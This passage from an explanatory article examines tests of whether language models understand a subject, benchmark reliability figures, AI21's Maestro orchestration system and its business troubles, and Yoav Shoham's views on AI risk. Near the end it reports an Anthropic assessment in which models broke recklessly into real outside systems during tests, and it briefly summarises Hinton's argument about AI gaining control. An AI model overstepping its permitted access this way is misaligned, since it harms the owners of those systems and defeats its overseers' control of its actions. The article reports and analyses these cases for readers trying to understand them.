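Teachers can find out what a pupil knows with fewer questions by asking for an explanation. A pupil who can correctly explain long multiplication has in effect shown how she would answer a huge number of questions she hasn't been asked. Leyton-Brown and Shoham added explanations to their test. If an agent says which procedure it used, the tester can credit the agent with a score on every question the procedure covers and use the remaining questions for the rest of the scope.

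In their example, half of the scope is multiplication and half is literature. The agent supplies a sound procedure for multiplication, so only the literature half remains uncertain, and the plausible ranges for the whole scope are half as wide as before. Halving the range for the average through questions alone would take about four times as many, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The limit on ridiculous answers shrinks almost in proportion to the number of questions, so halving it would take about twice as many. With a RID of 0.001, 1,497 literature answers with no ridiculous ones among them now suffice, instead of 2,995 across the whole scope.

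For the general case, let *p* be the probability that a question falls under a given procedure, and let *r* be 1 if that procedure gives ridiculous answers and 0 if it doesn't. The highest plausible rate for the whole scope is

(sum of p × r over all procedures) + (share of the scope left over) × (highest plausible rate in that part)

To conclude that an agent does not understand, the tester puts the lowest plausible rate in the last bracket and checks whether the total exceeds RID. An agent can therefore fail because of its own explanation. If it gives an absurd procedure that covers 1% of the scope, the total is already 0.01, ten times a RID of 0.001.

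Only an unambiguous procedure counts, such as a program, an equation or a lookup in a definite table. Leyton-Brown and Shoham showed why with a puzzle they gave ChatGPT in November 2023. Event B took place during event A. Event C began after A began and ended before B ended. They asked whether B or C began first, which is impossible to tell. If A is a working day and B is a meeting from eleven to twelve, C could be a phone call at ten or at half past eleven. ChatGPT wrote that A started first, then concluded that the order was B, C, A. When they reminded it that events have duration, it changed the order to A, C, B. It supported both answers with neat, step-by-step explanations.

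The savings also depend on two assumptions, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham state. One is that the agent used the procedure it described. A language model writes its explanations the same way it writes its answers, by predicting text, so it could calculate a product some other way and then describe long multiplication because textbooks do. This assumption also fits poorly with their pragmatism, since it concerns what happened inside the model.

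The other assumption, that the agent will apply the procedure reliably to every question it covers, matters more to the result. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google give some reason to doubt it in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 easy questions in families of four close variants and tested 18 models. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. All five scored 100% on the families when given four tries, so they had the ability but didn't use it every time. Kelly and colleagues did not test the assumption directly, because they didn't ask the models to state a procedure and then check whether the models followed it. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where there may be no clear procedure to state.

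Software can make both assumptions safer. If the model writes a program and the system around it always runs that program on multiplication questions, an examiner can read the program and doesn't have to trust the model's account of itself. But then the whole system passes the test, and the language model may still be poor at multiplication.

### The verdict of 2024 and the models of 2026

Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models could not be said to understand any subject of real complexity, though they accepted that most models did well on very narrow subjects, such as the capital cities of countries. They didn't run the full test on any model, and based their conclusion on the exchange with ChatGPT and their view that such failures were common. They did not rule out machine understanding in the future, and left open whether it would come from larger models or from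 neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules, databases or conventional programs.

Models have improved a lot since then, so the 2024 paper can't show whether its verdict still holds. Humanity's First Exam comes closer to showing this, because it looks for mistakes that people would find absurd. In one question, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the seed for a family of questions only if it was simple, people could solve it without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure would look absurd.

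If one treats the exam as a scope and scores every wrong answer 0, even the best models fail, because they were wrong on 2% to 4% of single tries, 20 to 40 times a RID of 0.001. But this isn't a fair estimate of how often they give ridiculous answers in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues also kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. A model that miscounts the mugs by one may also deserve more than 0. The exam is too short to show that a model meets the condition. Even if all 544 questions were independent, a true error rate of 0.55% would still be plausible after a perfect score.

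The exam does bear on another of Leyton-Brown and Shoham's worries, that whoever draws up a scope may leave out questions that seem too obvious to ask. Leyton-Brown and Shoham weren't sure how much this mattered, because a model without such background knowledge would presumably also fail on harder questions. But Kelly and colleagues found models that do advanced mathematics and still make mistakes on elementary tasks, so an examiner who asks only hard questions could miss weaknesses. The risk is probably greatest in scopes that include pictures.

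Leyton-Brown and Shoham also wanted models to admit ignorance, and there are now figures for how often models guess instead. The firm Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals to answer. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was much higher for OpenAI's newest models, at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

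These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. If two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly, the one with a rate of 4% gives wrong answers to 1.6% of all questions, and the one with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 23.6%. This large difference suggests that some leading models had learned to decline questions they couldn't answer correctly, while others of similar ability had not.

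Neither percentage is an estimate of RID, since a wrong answer need not be ridiculous. Dating an obscure court ruling to 1987 instead of 1988, for example, is wrong but not absurd. A model that professes not to know something obvious would deserve a 0 from Leyton-Brown and Shoham, but in this measure its refusal lowers the rate. The test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, just over the 2,995 clean answers needed for a RID of 0.001. If graders found none of a model's answers ridiculous, the model would meet that condition for the whole mixture of subjects, though not for law or health separately.

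### Who marks the answers, and whether people would pass

This mathematics depends on scores that someone has to assign. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence that human examiners are inconsistent. In one study, 28 graders of computing work used the same marking scheme but hardly agreed with one another, or with themselves when they marked the same work again. In a British clinical examination for doctors, differences in strictness between examiners changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25.

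People may well agree more about whether an answer is absurd than about whether an essay deserves 62 or 68. But with a limit this low, even a tiny amount of grading error can spoil the result. Suppose a model never gives a ridiculous answer, but a grader wrongly marks one acceptable answer in a thousand as ridiculous. The model then has only a 5% chance of answering 2,995 questions without having any answer marked ridiculous. Asking more questions won't help, because the measured rate of ridiculous answers will settle at 0.001, which is exactly the limit. A second grader could check every answer the first one marks as ridiculous. This would remove most false alarms with little extra work, but it would not catch absurd answers that the first grader missed.

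Leyton-Brown and Shoham also let examiners add to the list of ridiculous answers after the test, since nobody can foresee them all and developers could train a model to avoid a published list. But an examiner who dislikes a result could then change it by adding to the list, unless someone else decides what counts as ridiculous without knowing which model gave the answer.

People might not pass Shoham's test either. On SimpleBench, which has more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, nine people averaged 83.7%, and its makers have since crossed out their claim that this beat every model. *FlowBench* (2026) reports how people and models did on questions about the positions of objects after something in a scene has moved. People got 87.2% right when comparing positions and 71.3% when judging whether objects were within a certain distance, while GPT-6 Astra got 94.2% and 85.6%. The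 comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. In one group of questions, where the movement had changed which object was nearer, people scored 54%, and all their wrong answers had been right before the movement.

All of these averages except the 54% would meet a passing grade of 0.7, though 71.3% barely does. Whether people would stay within RID depends on how an examiner scores their mistakes. Someone who calls it ridiculous to overlook a movement would have to conclude that people don't understand where things are. Setting RID at the rate people achieve in the same scope would avoid this, but someone would first have to measure that rate, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham concede that no school test could be long enough to measure it. An examiner could ask 100 people 100 questions each and pool the answers to get a rate for the group, but that wouldn't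 show whether any one of them understands the subject.

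## Shoham on unreliable models, AI risk and AI21's response

Shoham thinks so few companies let language models answer their customers mainly because every ridiculous answer hurts the company. He made this argument in *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*, published in Fortune in February 2025. A language model draws its answer from a probability distribution, so nobody knows how good the next answer will be. Companies could either avoid such models or prompt them and pray. He cited a study by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in which only 6% of corporate generative AI projects reached production. He blamed the low rate partly on a natural learning curve but mostly on the nature of the technology.

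A month later he told Globes that in business, anyone who is brilliant 95% of the time and talks nonsense the other 5% is "dead". The nonsense is hard to spot because it is buried in long, otherwise good text. He repeated the percentages to CTech in April 2026, and this time also cited high costs and the difficulty of seeing how a model reached its conclusion. The AWS figure covers only how many projects launched, not why the others stopped, so it can't show which of these obstacles matters most.

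Whether 5% nonsense is fatal depends on how much the nonsense costs. If each good answer saves a company $10, 95 good answers save $950, and five bad ones cancel that out if they cost $190 each. A clumsy product description costs much less than $190, but bad advice about surgery can cost far more. Shoham, who sculpts as a hobby, drew the same distinction when he told CTech that a sculptor loses little by mistaking chalk for flint. He also thinks AI is already excellent for brainstorming and much routine work. So "dead" is too strong for business in general, but about right for work where errors are expensive and hard to notice.

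### Twenty steps in a row

Shoham's argument is strongest for long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability *e*, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct result is (1 − e)ⁿ. If a checker catches and corrects a share *c* of the errors, the chance rises to (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. The table shows both chances for 20 steps.

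| Success rate per step | All 20 steps right, no checker | All 20 right, checker corrects nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |

The first row is close to the estimate that Ori Goshen, Shoham's co-founder, gave in a 2025 talk. According to *AI all the work*, Plushcap's summary of that talk, he said language models are about 90% accurate on single tasks and warned that the errors compound over many steps.

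Real errors aren't independent, so the true completion rate can be higher or lower. Suppose a model gets every step right on 19 tasks out of 20 and every step wrong on the twentieth. It is right on 95% of steps, as in the second row, but it completes 95% of its tasks instead of 36%. The completion rate is therefore higher than the table shows when errors cluster in a few hard tasks. But a model may also become less accurate as a task grows longer and it has more to keep track of, and then the rate is below 36%.

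### From MRKL to Maestro

AI21's first technical response was a design called MRKL, pronounced "miracle", which Karpas, Abend and colleagues, including Shoham, described in *MRKL Systems* (2022). A MRKL system has a language model, a set of tools such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database, and a router that sends each question to one of them. If someone asks how many apples there are in 37 crates of 48, the router extracts the two numbers and the operation, and passes 37 × 48 to the calculator, which returns 1,776. A question that suits none of the tools goes to the language model.

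The calculator doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, but the router can still misinterpret the question and send the calculator the wrong sum. Tool use has since become standard, and it still has this weakness. Shoham told CTech that ChatGPT also has a system behind it that chooses a model or a tool.

By the time of the Fortune article, developers had also begun training models, most famously OpenAI's o1, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Shoham thought these models useful but suggested calling them "large musing models". He considered them still unreliable because they searched the huge space of possible chains poorly, couldn't separate sound reasoning from text that was merely likely, and couldn't match their effort to the problem. People had reported o1 "thinking" for 30 minutes, at a cost of several dollars. He proposed orchestration, in which software would combine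 models with search, tools and ordinary code, check the results and control the cost.

Shoham's company, AI21, sells the kind of system he recommends. It launched its orchestration system, Maestro, exactly one month after the article appeared. SiliconANGLE's *AI21 debuts Maestro AI planning and orchestration system* (2025) describes how it works. A user supplies a prompt and a list of requirements, which may include a cost limit. Maestro breaks a complex task into smaller steps, simulates several ways of carrying them out, and picks the one most likely to produce a correct answer. It then checks the answer and keeps a log of every step for people to inspect.

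AI21's *Walkthrough guide* explains how Maestro checks a model's output. Suppose a shop wants a reply to a customer whose vacuum cleaner has broken. The reply must be under 120 words, give the deadline for returns and promise no refund. Maestro has a model write a draft and scores it from 0 to 1 on each requirement. If the draft scores 1, 0.4 and 1, Maestro revises it to fix the deadline and scores it again. The cycle ends when every score is 1 or the budget runs out, so the shop can still receive a reply that fails a requirement. The shop can ask for a report of the scores, which would show which requirement the reply failed.

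Maestro has since become more of a tool for choosing among designs. Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* quotes AI21's explanation that Maestro learns to predict the cost and chance of success of each combination of models, tools and methods, then runs simulations to find the best. This could be worth paying for. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per question and gets 80% right, and a better one costs 20 cents. If a perfect checker sends only the cheap model's failures to the better one, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20, or 5 cents, and the answers are at least as good as if the better model had answered every question. A poor checker that misses some failures would lower the cost but let more wrong answers through.

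### What the results show

AI21's figures for Maestro are impressive but hard to interpret. In its press release, AI21 (2025), the company promised "guaranteed quality" and said that Maestro made GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 up to 50% more accurate on complex tasks with several requirements. That is only the best case, and its size depends on whether AI21 meant a relative increase or percentage points. If a model met the requirements 40% of the time before, a 50% gain could mean 60% or 90%. According to SiliconANGLE, AI21 also said that reasoning models such as o3-mini could answer more than 95% of prompts correctly with Maestro.

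That is barely better than the 95% that Shoham calls fatal. The comparison is a little harsh, because the figure in the press release is for instruction-following accuracy, and a reply that breaks a word limit isn't nonsense. But it is also generous, because a reply can follow every instruction and still contain a false statement.

*Position* (2026), a paper about coding benchmarks from outside the company, gives some support for orchestration. It says that the software around a model, or the context the model receives, can change a score as much as moving to the next model generation. The support is only partly independent, because one of the two sources it cites for this is AI21's work.

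A greater difficulty is that a checker may miss the same kinds of error that the model makes. Suppose the checker can't detect half of the model's errors but corrects nine in ten of the rest. If the model gets 95% of steps right before checking, the chance of getting 20 steps right is then 57%, well below the 90% in the table. Running the same checker twice would hardly help.

AI21 found a fault like this in Maestro. According to Plushcap's *April 2026 Summaries* (2026), the language model that judged coding solutions rated short, clean ones above less polished ones that worked. AI21's researchers first suspected that the model had been trained on the benchmark's answers, but the bias persisted on newer problems that couldn't have been in its training data. They largely fixed it by giving the model more detailed instructions to put correctness and completeness first. AI21 deserves credit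 for publishing this, but finding the fault depended on someone already knowing what a correct solution was.

Automated tests of the code avoid a judge's preference for tidy answers, but they also miss problems. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), software project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed such tests. They would have rejected about half, as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported. The models in that study were older and had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. Even so, a company relying only on the tests would have accepted a lot of code that its own engineers didn't want.

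Shoham made his boldest claim about reliability when discussing Jamba, AI21's family of language models, which accepted prompts of up to 256,000 tokens (pieces of words). When Globes asked him in March 2025 whether Jamba ever made mistakes, he replied that "we're talking about almost zero errors" and that its users had seen almost nothing bizarre. He gave the example of One Zero, a digital bank that used Jamba to answer customers.

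He gave no count of the answers or of who had checked them. At an error rate of one in a thousand, which some people might call almost zero, a bank that receives 10,000 questions a month would send out ten absurd replies. The claim also covers only the errors somebody noticed, and he had said a few sentences earlier that such errors are hard to recognise. The interviewers objected that Jamba was missing from the top of public rankings such as Hugging Face's. He answered that business customers take little notice of them. He had a point, since a general ranking can't show how often a model fails on a narrow set of questions about bank accounts. But that leaves only his word to support the claim, and AI21's own guide to Maestro warns that language models often fail to meet every requirement in a prompt, and does not exempt Jamba.

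Shoham's forecast for the industry was too optimistic, by his own account. In Fortune, he predicted that orchestrated systems would be mature enough by the end of 2025 for companies to deploy them widely. In April 2026, he told CTech that systems people can trust were still a significant distance away and that nobody yet had a "fire-and-forget" assistant.

### Too dumb or too smart

Shoham's concern with reliability also shapes his view of AI's dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Shoham told Globes that he had great respect for Hinton but disagreed with him. He said it was an open question whether machines can compete with human intelligence, and a stretch to go from there to "death notices for the human race". He worried more that AI was "too dumb", because its mistakes could be absolute nonsense. A year later he told CTech that the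 utopian and apocalyptic forecasts both assume a technology of unlimited power. According to a summary of *Stop Prompting and Praying*, he has also called artificial general intelligence, the idea of a machine that matches people in every area, a distraction from what AI can do now.

Hinton's argument requires only a system that is better than people at gaining control, not one with unlimited power. He points out that identical copies of a digital model can pool what each has learned, which people can't do, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more control over the surroundings. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within three decades at 10% to 20%. This is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and Shoham is entitled to doubt it. But if nobody knows whether machines will match us, as Shoham says, then nobody knows that the chance is small either,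 and even a 1% chance of extinction would deserve a good deal of attention.

Evidence from 2026 makes "too dumb" harder to defend as a general description. In November, an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Shoham allowed for such successes in his Fortune article, writing that reasoning models sometimes succeed in fields like mathematics that have clear ways to verify an answer. A model can produce many bad proofs before a good one if somebody can tell them apart, but a bank's customers have no such protection from a model's mistakes. Humanity's First Exam also found that models still fail on elementary questions. Even so, a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is "dumb as a rock", Shoham's phrase for AI at its worst, only on some tasks.

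The security evidence supports part of what each man says. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

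Ignoring such signs is a failure of judgement, much as Shoham would predict. But a less capable model couldn't have broken in, so the danger came from skill combined with poor judgement, and improving skill alone would increase the danger. This doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it does suggest that checking a model's answers, as Maestro does, isn't enough for agents that act on other people's systems, because the harm may come before there is an answer to check.

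Shoham also fears that people will use AI to deceive. He told Globes that AI's ability to imitate voices and faces "keeps me up at night", because trust depends so much on recognising people we know. He also worries about the shared information that liberal democracy depends on. He said people already have more of it than they can sort, and a growing part is neither accurate nor innocent. These dangers don't require a superhuman machine, and a faked voice can fool people even if the model that produced it understands nothing.

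On the economy, Shoham told CTech that AI was somewhat overhyped in the short term but might prove underhyped over ten years, so companies should invest now. He thinks AI changes the tasks within a job more than it removes jobs. He expects law firms, for instance, to charge for the value of their work instead of the hours it took. He suspects that some companies that blame AI for layoffs had hired too many people. His view of the workplace, according to an October 2025 headline on CTech's *AI21 Labs* page, was that "AI will become another employee".

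### AI21 as a test of the argument

AI21 was looking for a buyer by the end of 2025, although a company that sells reliability should do well if unreliability is what keeps companies from using AI. Its investors included Nvidia, Google and Intel, and it was valued at $1.4 billion in 2023. Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit* reported in December 2025 that it wanted more than $2 billion and that Nvidia was one of several companies in talks. Goshen told employees that a report of a deal with Nvidia was false, but he confirmed the talks.

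(The sums in these reports vary because of one funding round. SiliconANGLE gave AI21's total as $336 million in March 2025. Orbach (2026), in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים* ("After layoffs of more than 60% of the workforce"), gives $636 million, which includes a $300 million round from 2025. CTech reported in January 2026 that AI21 had never closed that round.)

The Nvidia talks reached senior levels and then failed, according to CTech's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through*. Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, then discussed buying AI21. On 18 May 2026 AI21 announced that those talks had also ended without a sale, and that it was cutting its staff from about 180 to about 70. CTech's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* reported that AI21 would stop selling its language models, which didn't bring in enough steady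 revenue, and would concentrate on Maestro. AI21 had signed contracts for Maestro worth tens of millions of dollars, including one with Nebius.

Those contracts are weaker evidence of demand because there is another account of the money. In CTech's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*, sources say that Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for AI21's team, much of which would move to Nebius's offices. AI21 denies that it has been sold and describes the deal as a commercial partnership. If both accounts refer to the same payment, it may be better evidence of the engineers' value than of demand for Maestro. CTech also wrote that AI21 would stop developing Jamba, but Globes wrote that the remaining staff would keep improving the algorithms of the company's language models.

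Dropping the models fits Shoham's view that a language model is necessary but not sufficient, and Globes reported that Maestro had grown faster than AI21's other products. But CTech cites industry estimates that AI21's revenue stayed below $50 million a year, while Cohere, which also sells to businesses, had annualized revenue of about $200 million and Mistral about $400 million. Businesses were evidently willing to pay for language models despite their errors, and they bought more from AI21's rivals. Shoham may have been right about what models lack, but AI21 may still have had little to sell because larger companies could build tools and checks into their own products.

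CTech's explanation was that AI21 had spread itself too thinly, from the Wordtune writing assistant to business software, and had kept an expensive organisation ready for a breakthrough that never came. Critics told CTech that the company had tried to educate the market instead of adapting to it. Shoham had been less sure what AI21 got wrong. When Globes asked him in 2025 whether it should have launched a public chatbot, he said he didn't know, and that doing so would have meant raising a few hundred million dollars more.

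Shashua told AI21 in July 2026 that he was leaving the company and its board. Shoham and Goshen, whom CTech had described in May as co-chief executives, remained. In November they spoke about the crisis to Gilad (2026), in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה* ("We went through five stages of grief in an hour"). By then AI21 had changed its business focus four times. The two founders discussed their mistakes, their parting from Shashua, which the article calls healthy, and a new product. Nvidia, which had decided against buying the company, has embraced the product.
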